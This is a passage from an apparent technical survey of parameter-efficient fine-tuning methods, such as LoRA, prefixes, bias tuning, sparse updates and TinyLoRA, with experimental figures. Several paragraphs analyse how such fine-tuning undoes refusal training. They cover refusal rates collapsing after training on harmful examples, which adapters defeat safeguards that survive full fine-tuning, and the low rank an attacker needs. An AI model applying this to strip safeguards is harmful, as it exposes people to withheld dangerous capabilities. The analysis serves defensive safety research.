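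A prefix could also combine skills. A 12-position prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding 1, which the model had never seen as a single task, but only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. LoRA at rank 1 on the feed-forward matrices reached 92% on that counting task, while a prefix with exactly as many trainable parameters got 0%, so the prefix did not fail for lack of parameters.

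The proof applies to one attention layer with fixed inputs. In a deeper model, a prefix changes the hidden states that reach the next layer, which can indirectly change attention there. It still cannot change the matrices that compare queries with keys, and Petrov and colleagues consider it less expressive than full-parameter fine-tuning even across layers. They also build transformers by hand in which a single trained vector can specify any mapping from an input token to an output token. Those models look up the answer in the vector, which ordinary pre-trained models do not do. The failures to learn new tasks all come from toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far they apply to large models, which learn far more skills in pre-training.

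Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on the algebra of attention. They treat a pre-trained model as a Bayesian predictor that starts with the range of tasks in its training data and narrows that range as it processes its input. The best prompt narrows the range to the target task. If no prompt can do this, only changing the weights will help.

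A prefix may be enough to bring out knowledge that a model withholds only because of its refusal training. Petrov and colleagues take the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that current safety training masks unwanted skills rather than removing them. A prefix should be much less useful for teaching a subject that the developer filtered out of the pre-training data, whereas LoRA has no comparable limit on how it can change attention.

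### Biases, scaling vectors and edits to hidden states

Many layers compute Wx + b, where b is a list of constants called the bias. *BitFit* (2021) trains only these biases and a small output layer for the task. The biases make up 0.09% of the parameters in the smaller version of BERT and 0.08% in the larger one. If every matrix and both normalisation steps in the 4,096-wide layer had a bias, the layer would contain 45,056 bias values, or 0.02% of its parameters. The number of biases grows with the width and the number of weights with its square, so bias tuning trains a smaller share of wider models. Some models, including Meta's Llama models, use these matrices without biases.

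BitFit matched full-parameter fine-tuning on several classification tasks. According to *Unfreeze with Care* (2022), a random subset of the parameters does worse, so where the biases are matters as well as how many there are. A change to the query bias adds a different amount to each token's score, depending on its key. It can therefore change relative attention, which a much larger prefix in the same layer cannot. A change to the key bias adds the same amount to every score, which softmax cancels, unless the model rotates keys by position after adding the bias. This fits BitFit's finding that training only the query biases and those of the widening feed-forward matrix still rivals full-parameter fine-tuning.

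Scaling vectors multiply hidden activations instead of adding to them. The best-known version, (IA)³ (2022), trains three vectors per layer, which rescale the keys, the values and the widened activations inside the feed-forward block. All their entries start at 1. The example layer needs 4,096 + 4,096 + 16,384 = 24,576 parameters. Multiplying one output of a matrix by 1.1 is the same as multiplying that row of weights by 1.1, so a row (3, 4) becomes (3.3, 4.4). The method can strengthen or weaken a feature that the row already computes, but it cannot turn (3, 4) into (4, 3). Every row can get its own factor, so the total change to the matrix usually has full rank even though the method can only rescale rows.

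Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, edits hidden states directly. *ReFT* (2024) takes the idea from interpretability research, where experimenters change a model's internal states to find out what they do. The main version, LoReFT, picks r perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix U, and replaces the part of h that lies along them. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes it as

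```
h + U (Vᵀh + b − Uᵀh)
```

The last term removes the current coordinates of h in the chosen directions, and Vᵀh + b supplies new ones. For example, if h is (3, 4), U is the single direction (1, 0), V is (0, 1) and b is 1, the first coordinate changes from 3 to 4 + 1 = 5 and the second stays at 4. At rank 4 and width 4,096, one edit has 32,772 parameters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* notes that rank 4 or more is often sufficient, and treats rank-4 LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models.

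*HEFT* (2025) describes the hypothesis behind ReFT as being that editing hidden representations is more powerful and efficient than updating weights. This is a claim about where concepts are stored, and LoReFT's formula alone doesn't support it. At any one position, LoReFT is a linear map plus a constant, which is simpler than a bottleneck adapter. Its main difference from LoRA is that the user can apply it to only a few chosen tokens.

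### One formula for most methods

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) showed that bottleneck adapters, prefixes and LoRA all add a term Δh to a hidden state. Δh is a scaled BAx for LoRA and W_up f(W_down h) for a bottleneck adapter. For a prefix, Δh is an average of the prefix's values, and the layer mixes this average into the hidden state using the weights λ and 1 − λ from the formula above.

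A prefix resembles a bottleneck adapter. The prefix keys act as W_down, the prefix values as W_up and softmax as f, and the number of prefix positions sets the inner width. But a prefix, like LoRA, computes Δh from the layer's input, in parallel with the layer, while an ordinary adapter computes it from the layer's output. A prefix also gives each attention head its own correction, and attention usually has many heads, each handling a slice of the width.

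He, Ma and colleagues used the comparison to recombine the parts. Moving a feed-forward adapter from after the layer to beside it raised its BLEU score on English-to-Romanian translation from 35.6 to 36.4. The table shows some of their results on translation, scored with BLEU, and on news summaries, scored with ROUGE-2. Both measure overlap with human-written reference texts.

| Method | Parameters trained | Summaries | Translation |
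|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | 100% | 21.94 | 37.3 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.1% | 15.98 | 21.0 |
| Bias tuning | 0.1% | 17.32 | 26.4 |
| Prefix, 200 positions | 3.6% | 20.46 | 35.6 |
| Bottleneck adapter, one per layer | 7.2% | 20.89 | 36.9 |
| LoRA, feed-forward | 7.2% | 21.29 | 36.8 |
| Short prefix and parallel adapter | 6.7% | 21.90 | 37.5 |

Bias tuning did far worse here than on classification, where it came within three points of full-parameter fine-tuning. Changes to the feed-forward part generally did better than changes to attention, but with only 0.1% of the parameters, a short prefix, which changes attention, scored 35.2 on translation, while a feed-forward adapter scored 33.0. These results are from 2021, on models that are tiny by current standards. Learning rates can greatly distort comparisons between LoRA variants, so the order of the last three rows is weak evidence of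 which method is better. The large gaps at the top of the table are more reliable.

### Changing weights or adding computation

The common formula does not show whether an ordinary set of weights could produce the same result. LoRA, bias tuning, (IA)³ and sparse updates all ultimately give existing parameters new values. The counts below are for the example layer.

| Method | Trainable numbers | Equals a change to existing weights? |
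|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16, on two matrices | 262,144 | yes |
| Bias tuning | 45,056 | yes, if the model has biases |
| (IA)³ | 24,576 | yes |
| Sparse update of 10% of the weights | 20.1 million | yes |
| Two bottleneck adapters, width 16 | 270,368 | no |
| Prefix, 16 positions | 131,072 | no |
| LoReFT, rank 4, one edit | 32,772 | not in general |

A bottleneck adapter can't be merged exactly into the base weights because it contains a nonlinear function. A prefix can't be merged exactly because λ varies with the query in a way that no fixed matrix reproduces. LoReFT could be absorbed into a preceding matrix if it applied to that matrix's output at every position, but users normally apply it at selected positions and to states that combine the outputs of several layers. A large enough change to the base weights may still imitate any of these methods on the inputs that matter, but this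 isn't guaranteed.

A safeguard that survived every possible run of full-parameter fine-tuning, and therefore LoRA as well, might not survive a bottleneck adapter or a prefix, because these turn the model into a function that its original parameters cannot express. Adapters and prefixes also leave all the published weights unchanged, so someone using them on a model with a hidden subset of weights never has to alter the frozen complement.

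### Sparse updates

A sparse update trains only the existing weights that a mask selects. Each training step multiplies the gradient elementwise by the mask, which can be random or learned. Some kinds of fine-tuning, notably reinforcement learning, tend to leave most weights almost unchanged even without a mask.

In *Lottery Ticket Adaptation* (LoTA), Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024) choose the mask with a trial run. They fine-tune all the weights, record how far each one moved, and mark the 10% that moved most. They then reset the model to its original weights and train again, changing only the marked weights. The name refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have matched the whole network if trained alone.

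When used to train the open-weight model Mistral-7B to follow instructions, LoTA and full-parameter fine-tuning each won 19.0% of comparisons against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge. LoRA won 15.3%, even after Panda and colleagues searched over its rank and learning rate. On school mathematics, LoTA scored 59.3% and LoRA 57.0%, each with a margin of error of about one point, so that difference is less certain. LoTA and LoRA both beat full-parameter fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning.

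A random mask of the same size lost about 20% of the performance on instructions, almost the same as LoRA. A mask chosen from a trial run on 1% of the data lost half as much. Keeping only the top 1% of weights from a full trial run lowered the win rate to 13.1%, but choosing them in two stages, with a 10% mask first, brought it back up to 17.4%.

LoTA reduces only the number of weights that change. Its trial run is ordinary full-parameter fine-tuning, with the same memory requirements, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that any PEFT method will train faster. The files are also large because each changed weight takes 40 bits, 32 for its value and 8 for its position. A 10% update to the example layer therefore takes about 100 megabytes, while the rank-16 LoRA factors for that layer take half a megabyte at 16 bits per number.

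The advantage of sparse updates is that two of them can change different weights. Panda and colleagues trained Mistral to follow instructions and then fine-tuned it on a mixture of mathematics, reasoning and database queries. With full-parameter training in both stages, the win rate on instructions fell from 19.0% to 0.5%. It was 15.9% when they used LoTA for the first stage and restricted the second to weights that the first had not used. They also fine-tuned the instruction-following model on 100 harmful examples. Its refusal rate fell from 93.1% to 19.1% with full-parameter training, and to 63.4% when the two stages again changed different weights.

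A company that sells fine-tuning could require its customers to use such a mask. Panda and colleagues do not propose the method as a defence for released weights, because anyone who has the weights can ignore the mask.

### Masking a low-rank update

A mask can also restrict a LoRA correction to certain rows of the weight matrix. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the adapted matrix from W + BA to W + MBA, where M is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. Each zero on the diagonal switches off one row of the correction. Because MB is just B with some rows set to zero, the correction still has low rank and is still computed through two thin matrices.

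Masking individual entries of a low-rank update can raise its rank. For example, the column (1, 2, 3) times the row (4, 5, 6) gives a matrix of rank 1. Keeping only its first and third rows leaves the rank at 1, but keeping only its diagonal (4, 10 and 18) raises the rank to 3. The software would also have to form the whole product before masking it. Masking the entries of B and A separately avoids this step, though the product can still be dense. *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters* (Damirchi, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse subnetworks within the factors can match ordinary dense adapters.

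Yu and colleagues wanted to add refusals to a model without damaging its other abilities, so they looked for the rows of the feed-forward matrices that already produce refusals. They froze the weights and gave each row a trainable score, which they rounded to 1 (keep) or 0 (remove) in the forward pass. They trained the scores to make the model refuse harmful requests when it used only the kept rows and comply when it used only the others, with a penalty on the number kept. The kept rows made up less than 1% of the model.

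They then trained three models to refuse harmful requests, using two training objectives for each. On HarmBench, fewer harmful requests succeeded with the masked update than with plain LoRA in three of the six cases, the same number in one and more in two. When Llama-3-8B was trained on examples of refusals, 5.7% of harmful requests succeeded with the mask and 17.0% without it. The masked model also refused fewer harmless requests, 1.6% compared with 18.8% for plain LoRA. When Qwen-2.5-7B was trained the same way, 6.9% of harmful requests succeeded with the mask and 0.6% without it.

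The choice of rows mattered more consistently. In repeated runs with that objective, 5% to 11% of harmful requests succeeded with the chosen masks, compared with 13% to 20% with masks of the same size on random rows. But separate searches on the same model produced masks that overlapped by an average of only 26%, so several different sets of rows could lower the success rate.

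## Why few trainable parameters can be enough, and when they are not

A rank-16 adapter often has less than 1% as many parameters as the weight matrix it modifies, yet in many tests training it works about as well as training the whole matrix. One explanation is that many settings of a large model's weights solve any given task, so even a heavily restricted search can find one.

### Intrinsic dimension

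Suppose a model has three weights and solves its task whenever they add up to 6. The weights start at (1, 1, 1). We pick a random direction, say (1, 2, −1), and train a single number t, which sets how far to move along it. At t = 1.5 the weights are (2.5, 4, −0.5), which add up to 6. Almost any other direction would also have worked, because the solutions form a plane, and a line crosses a plane unless the two are parallel.

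Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, turned this idea into a measurement. They write a network's D weights as

```
θ = θ₀ + P z
```

where θ₀ holds the starting weights, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training changes only z. The experimenter repeats the run with larger and larger d until the network first performs well enough, usually at 90% of the score that training all the weights would give. That value of d is the measured intrinsic dimension. For a small network with 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits, it was about 750.

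*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of solutions. In the three-weight example, this is 3 − 2 = 1. A network with far more weights than training examples usually has a high-dimensional set of solutions, so its intrinsic dimension is small.

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) started from pre-trained weights instead of random ones. With only 200 trainable parameters, the text model RoBERTa reached 90% of its full-parameter performance on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that pre-training lowers the intrinsic dimension of later tasks, and that larger models tend to have lower intrinsic dimensions after the same number of pre-training updates.

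The 90% threshold makes these figures look more impressive than they are. MRPC has only two possible answers, so a model that always gave the more common answer would get at least half the examples right. Reaching the last 10% of the performance may also take far more than 200 trainable parameters. Still, the result shows why a model's size is a poor guide to how many trainable parameters its fine-tuning needs.

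Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide to the AI company's fine-tuning service, describes LoRA as a computationally efficient random projection of this kind. The comparison fits best at the start of training, when the matrix A is still random. Training then updates A too, so the projection is no longer limited to its initial random directions.

### When a LoRA adapter runs out of capacity

The most systematic comparison of LoRA with full-parameter training is *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025. The company's service is built on LoRA, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it described its settings in enough detail for others to repeat the work. It fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each condition. The supervised runs made one pass through either Tulu3, an instruction-following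 dataset, or part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning, and were compared by loss rather than by the quality of the models' answers.

Full-parameter training and high-rank LoRA followed nearly the same loss curve, which fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. Lower-rank LoRA followed that curve at first, then fell behind, generally sooner the lower the rank. Its loss kept falling, but each further example lowered it less. On a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full-parameter training on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, which may be chance.

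The LoRA Primer suggests, as a very rough rule, choosing a rank that gives the adapter at least as many parameters as the training data has completion tokens, which are the tokens the model learns to produce. Adapters on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B have about 2.7 million parameters per unit of rank, so rank 32 would be enough for about 87 million tokens.

Simple arithmetic makes the rule plausible. A language model's loss is typically around 1 bit per token, and the total loss over a first pass through the data is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it. Thinking Machines cites earlier experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. One parameter per token therefore gives about twice the capacity needed to memorise the data, and learning the general pattern should take less. How much less is unknown, so nobody can yet predict exactly where a given adapter will fall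 behind.

Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, ran into the limit while training a model to write clinical notes. With 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, ranks 1 and 4 began to lag behind full-parameter training, while rank 8 and above kept up. For those 30 million tokens, the rule of thumb gives rank 11 on a model like Llama-3.1-8B. This is close to the rank 8 that was enough here, though the rule's number depends on the model.

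### Which layers to adapt

Thinking Machines found that putting adapters only on the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues and many later users did, works less well than putting them on the feed-forward part. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on attention did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward part, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further gain. The same held in a small supervised run, in reinforcement learning, and for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that processes each token with only a few of its many feed-forward blocks.

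A possible reason, suggested by Thinking Machines, is that early fine-tuning depends on how similar the gradients of different tokens are. If two tokens have similar gradients, a step that improves the prediction of one also improves the other. This similarity is a sum over all the weights, so most of it comes from the feed-forward layers, which have the most weights. Adapters that cover these layers reproduce roughly the same pattern of similarities as full-parameter training, while adapters on attention alone miss most of the sum. This explanation is a theoretical approximation for small amounts of fine-tuning.

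The rank needed for a task therefore depends on where the adapters are. If LoRA fails to learn something with adapters only on the attention layers, moving them to other layers might help even if raising the rank does not.

### Large batches

A training step usually averages gradients over a batch of several examples. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA had a higher loss than full-parameter training when the batches were large. At a batch size of 32 the gap was small and shrank over time, but at larger sizes it persisted, and raising the rank did not reduce it. Thinking Machines therefore attributes the gap to training a product of two matrices instead of a single matrix. The gap may matter little in practice, because both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches.

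Full-parameter training also takes more multiplications per step than LoRA. For a square matrix of side N, it needs N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back and N² to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the weight gradient for the full matrix and adds 6Nr multiplications for its two thin matrices. At N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 33.9 million multiplications, about two-thirds of the 50.3 million for full-parameter training. This count leaves out the attention scores and the overhead of running many small operations, which may be why measured speeds vary so much more than one would expect from it.

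### A learning rate about ten times higher

LoRA's best learning rate was 9.8 times the best one for full-parameter training, according to a formula Thinking Machines fitted to learning-rate sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu3. The ratio showed no sign of depending on model width. According to the LoRA Primer, people who switch to LoRA often keep their old learning rate and wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly.

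The best learning rate for LoRA hardly depends on rank. Raising the rank shrinks LoRA's first step under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam. The correction (α/r)BA is α times the average of r products, each a column of B times a row of A. Under Adam, the expected first update to each product doesn't depend on r, so the expected update to their average doesn't either. At the start of training, the loss curves for different ranks were so close that the team suspected a bug. Over longer runs, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, and was somewhat lower at rank 1.

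Nobody has a good explanation for the factor of ten. LoRA at full rank should be directly comparable to full-parameter training, which suggests a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, but that would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32. The factor also depends on using α = 32 and the usual random initial values for A. Under Adam, α acts much like a learning rate, so a different α should give a different ratio.

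Short runs seem to need an even higher learning rate. Because B starts at zero, changes to A matter little at first and more as B grows. Thinking Machines suggests about 15 times the learning rate used for full fine-tuning for runs of up to roughly 100 steps, based on what it calls anecdotal evidence.

### Independent reproductions

mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, repeated the experiments on Qwen3-4B, using 6,400 examples for the supervised runs. LoRA again matched full-parameter training in both supervised and reinforcement learning, and its best learning rate was again about ten times higher. Low ranks had lower best rates, a somewhat stronger dependence on rank than in the original.

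In its guide *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 by reinforcement learning for 500 steps. A rank-1 adapter reached the same training reward as full-parameter training. Hugging Face set LoRA's learning rate to ten times the rate for full-parameter training and didn't test alternatives.

These checks confirm that LoRA can keep up with full-parameter training on small and medium datasets. They give much less evidence about where the limit lies, because only Baseten's two lowest-rank adapters were trained long enough to reach their capacity. In the LoTA experiments, by contrast, even a tuned LoRA fell behind full-parameter training at following instructions. Panda and colleagues judged the models' answers there rather than the loss, and models with the same loss can give answers of different quality.

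### How much information reinforcement learning supplies

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Suppose a model tries a problem four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. Subtracting the average from each reward gives that answer's advantage, which is 0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for each of the others. The most common methods, called policy-gradient methods, compute the gradient that would make each answer more likely and multiply it by that answer's advantage.

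In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the gradient of an answer's log-probability depends only on the model and the answer, so all information about which answers are good comes through the advantage. If the reward is either right or wrong, each answer provides at most 1 bit. This falls to about 0.47 bits if the model succeeds a tenth of the time, and to zero if it never succeeds. Supervised training provides information with every token of the example, so a thousand-token answer may provide about a thousand times as much.

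Thinking Machines applied this argument to its runs on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Consistent with this, rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full-parameter training on MATH and on GSM8K. The team chose Llama because Qwen's pre-training data had already improved its mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In larger runs on Qwen3-8B, performance improved almost identically with adapters of different ranks and with full-parameter training, including on AIME, a difficult American school competition.

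They also calculate that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers, and predict, but have not shown, that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its training.

The argument is incomplete because it limits how much the model can learn about what earns a reward, but not how large a weight change it needs to act on that information. One bit is enough to choose between answering in English and in Basque, but a model that cannot write Basque would need far more than one bit of information to learn how. Small adapters should therefore work when the base model can already produce the rewarded behaviour at least sometimes, which this kind of reinforcement learning also requires to get started.

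### Learning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small an adapter can get. Even at rank 1, ordinary LoRA needs two vectors for every matrix. LoRA-XS needs at least one number per matrix, which still comes to hundreds for a large model. Their method, TinyLoRA, also takes its frozen outer factors from the singular value decomposition of W, but replaces the small trainable matrix between them with

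```
R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ
```

where the P's are fixed random matrices and only the v's train. Several weight matrices can share the same v's. If all of them share a single one, the whole model has one trainable number. This is close to the intrinsic-dimension experiment, except that the random directions lie within the largest components of each weight matrix.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes) and 95% with 120. Supervised training with the same numbers of parameters reached 83% and 84%. They attribute the gap to the fact that supervised training has to fit everything in a worked solution, including much that is irrelevant to correctness, such as its wording, while a reward picks out what matters.

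The size of the gain is less certain. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but its results table lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. If 88.2% is correct, training 13 parameters adds less than four points, and the supervised runs made the model worse. Results from training on harder problems are more informative.

| Trainable numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
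|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Training just 13 parameters gives about two-thirds of the average improvement from full-parameter training, and training 196 gives 87%. The first and last rows come from an earlier study, so part of the difference may be due to how each team ran its tests.

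Counting bits does not fully explain this result. Three passes through GSM8K's 7,500 problems, with four answers each, produce 90,000 graded answers, which could supply up to 90,000 bits. The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, less than 1/400 of that, yet it still got most of the benefit. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly had to change its style, perhaps towards longer answers.

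Differences between models fit that explanation. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training, which would have left it less to learn. Larger models also needed fewer trainable parameters than smaller ones to get within 5% of the performance of full-parameter fine-tuning. All the tests are mathematical, so 13 parameters is not a general estimate of what fine-tuning requires.

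### Reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged

Full-parameter training can also leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the matrices, and nothing in the training was designed to limit their number.

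They then restarted from the original model and trained only the weights that had changed. Under PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the full run 69.8%. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the restricted run averaged 41.9% and the full run 40.3%. The two runs also ended at almost the same weights, with no difference larger than 0.0001. But finding the right weights required a full run first. A second run with a different random seed changed about 60% of the same weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

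Many of the weights counted as unchanged may have received updates too small to show in the published files. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. If training moves such a weight by 0.00002, it rounds back to its original value. The comparison also ignored differences of up to 0.00001.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. When a model learns from text close to what it would already write, few of its weights have to change. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made almost no difference to the sparsity.

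### The same pattern in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation can separate the effect of the data from the effect of a sparse reward. A student model generates its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token. If reinforcement learning updates were sparse only because the reward carries so little information, distillation should change many more weights.

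*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models and found that distillation on the student's own answers left between 64% and 83% of the weights unchanged. In one matched comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distillation left 83.0% unchanged, while supervised training on the teacher's answers left 26.6% unchanged. But the supervised run also used ten times the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, and its total change to the weights was about 17 times as large. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference comes from letting the student write its own answers.

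Yu, Ma and colleagues restarted distillation from the original student several times, training only a different subset of the weights each time. The table gives the best accuracy reached during training. For the text model, this is the average over two years of AIME, and for a model that also reads images, it is the accuracy on geometry problems.

| Weights allowed to change | Text model | Image-and-text model |
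|---|---|---|
| All | 35.52% | 55.72% |
| Those that the full run had changed | 35.10% | 54.24% |
| A random subset of the same size | 32.92% | 52.30% |

The discovered subset did better than the random one in both cases, so the choice of weights seems to matter. The evidence is thin, because each model had only one random subset and the comparison used the best point from each noisy curve. Training a random 17% of the weights probably still captured most of the gain, since the untrained text model averaged 26.8% in a separate evaluation that allowed longer answers. Choosing the wrong weights hurt modestly in these ordinarily pre-trained models, but it could hurt more in a model that pre-training has deliberately shaped around a hidden subset.

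### How sparse updates can have high rank and LoRA still work

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates from reinforcement learning have more than 99% of the maximum rank. This need not contradict the success of rank-1 LoRA, because rank counts every independent direction equally, however small the change along it. For example, a diagonal 3-by-3 matrix with entries 10, 0.01 and 0.01 has full rank, but setting the two small entries to zero barely changes it.

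Yu and colleagues tested this on the distilled text model. They kept only the largest 1% of the directions in each matrix's update, between 3 and 16 per matrix, and scaled the result up to the size of the original update. The model scored 41.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39.4% with the complete update and 29.2% before training. The rest of the update may have full rank, but it wasn't necessary for the gain on this test.

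The same operation cut the supervised model's accuracy from 38.3% to 1.7%. Scaling may be part of the reason. The supervised update was less concentrated, so restoring its original size meant scaling the remaining directions by a factor of about 2.6, compared with about 1.9 for distillation. Reducing a finished update to low rank is also a harsher test than LoRA, which trains a low-rank update from the start.

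Sparse full-rank updates and dense rank-1 updates can thus produce the same skill, as one would expect if the set of solutions is large. So the weights that a full-parameter run changes are not necessarily the ones that have to change.

### Continued pre-training and other large datasets

The clearest failures of low rank come from training that resembles pre-training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full-parameter training on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 instruction examples or about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA did substantially worse, especially in programming. In mathematics it came closer to full-parameter training but had to train for longer. In instruction tuning, high ranks closed most of the gap. LoRA did less damage to the model's other abilities than full-parameter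 training did.

A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain these results, because Biderman and colleagues also compared rates and found about the same tenfold ratio as Thinking Machines did later. Biderman's group suggests that rank may be the problem, since their full-parameter updates had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. That evidence is not enough by itself, because the distillation experiments show that an update can have a high rank even when most of that rank contributes little.

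The amount of data is a simpler explanation. By the rule of one parameter per token, 20 billion tokens would require a rank of about 7,300 on Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096. Any low-rank adapter falls far below that. Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA falls short in this setting, and in its later LoRA Primer it still tells users to expect worse results on large datasets.

Attacks on safeguards mostly involve far less data. Ten thousand harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each make 10 million tokens, for which the same rule gives rank 4. An even smaller adapter may be enough to undo refusal training. Restoring knowledge of a subject that the developer filtered out of the training data is closer to continued pre-training, so a low rank is more likely to limit an attacker in that case.

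## What a low-rank update changes in a frozen model

Two models with the same test score can have different weights and can behave differently on anything the test doesn't cover. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the text model RoBERTa reached 87.5% accuracy after full-parameter fine-tuning and 87.4% with rank-16 adapters. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (NeurIPS 2025), Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the weight matrices of models fine-tuned by each method to similar scores, and found a consistent difference that helps explain what fine-tuned models forget.

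### Comparing matrices by their singular values

In each column-times-row product of a singular value decomposition, which PiSSA uses for its starting factors, the row is an input direction, the column is the output direction that it leads to, and a number called the singular value sets how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along the way. The rows and columns, scaled to length 1, are the singular vectors. For example:

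```
| 2  1 |         | 0.5  0.5 |         |  0.5  −0.5 |
| 1  2 |  =  3 × | 0.5  0.5 |  +  1 × | −0.5   0.5 |
```

The matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are 3 and 1.

If a rank-1 update of size 4 lies along the first product, the matrix becomes (4, 3; 3, 4), with singular values 7 and 1 and unchanged singular directions. If the update instead adds 4 to the top-left entry, the matrix becomes (6, 1; 1, 2), with singular values of about 6.2 and 1.8. Its strongest direction is now (0.97, 0.23), which was not a singular vector before.

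Cosine similarity, ignoring sign, measures how close two directions are, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. The new direction has a similarity of 0.85 with the old first direction and 0.53 with the second. In two dimensions, every direction has a similarity of at least 0.71 with one of the two. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction can have a similarity of only 1/64 (about 0.016) with every one of the 4,096 singular vectors. A large matrix therefore has many possible directions that resemble none of its existing ones.

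### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues define an intruder dimension as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. To count intruders, they took the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix and compared each with all the singular vectors of the original matrix. They added up the counts over the whole model and repeated the procedure with many thresholds.

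They applied this to RoBERTa on six classification tasks, and to Llama models that other researchers had trained on mathematics, programming or instruction following. The LoRA models had many intruders, while fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, which count fairly similar directions as new. *VeFA* (2025) also reports LoRA intruders in the larger version of RoBERTa. The count alone is a crude measure, however, because a matrix with few intruders can still have a large part of its update in new directions, as *VeFA* notes.

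Intruders depend on rank, α and learning rate. With α set to twice the rank, intruders appeared in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. When α was fixed at 8 instead, RoBERTa had intruders at every rank and forgot more, at about the same test accuracy. Higher learning rates also produced more intruders.

Multiplying two trained matrices adds to the effect. If B and A each emphasise one shared direction three times as much as another, their product emphasises it nine times as much. When the team froze A at random values with equal singular values and trained only B, the number of intruder dimensions fell sharply.

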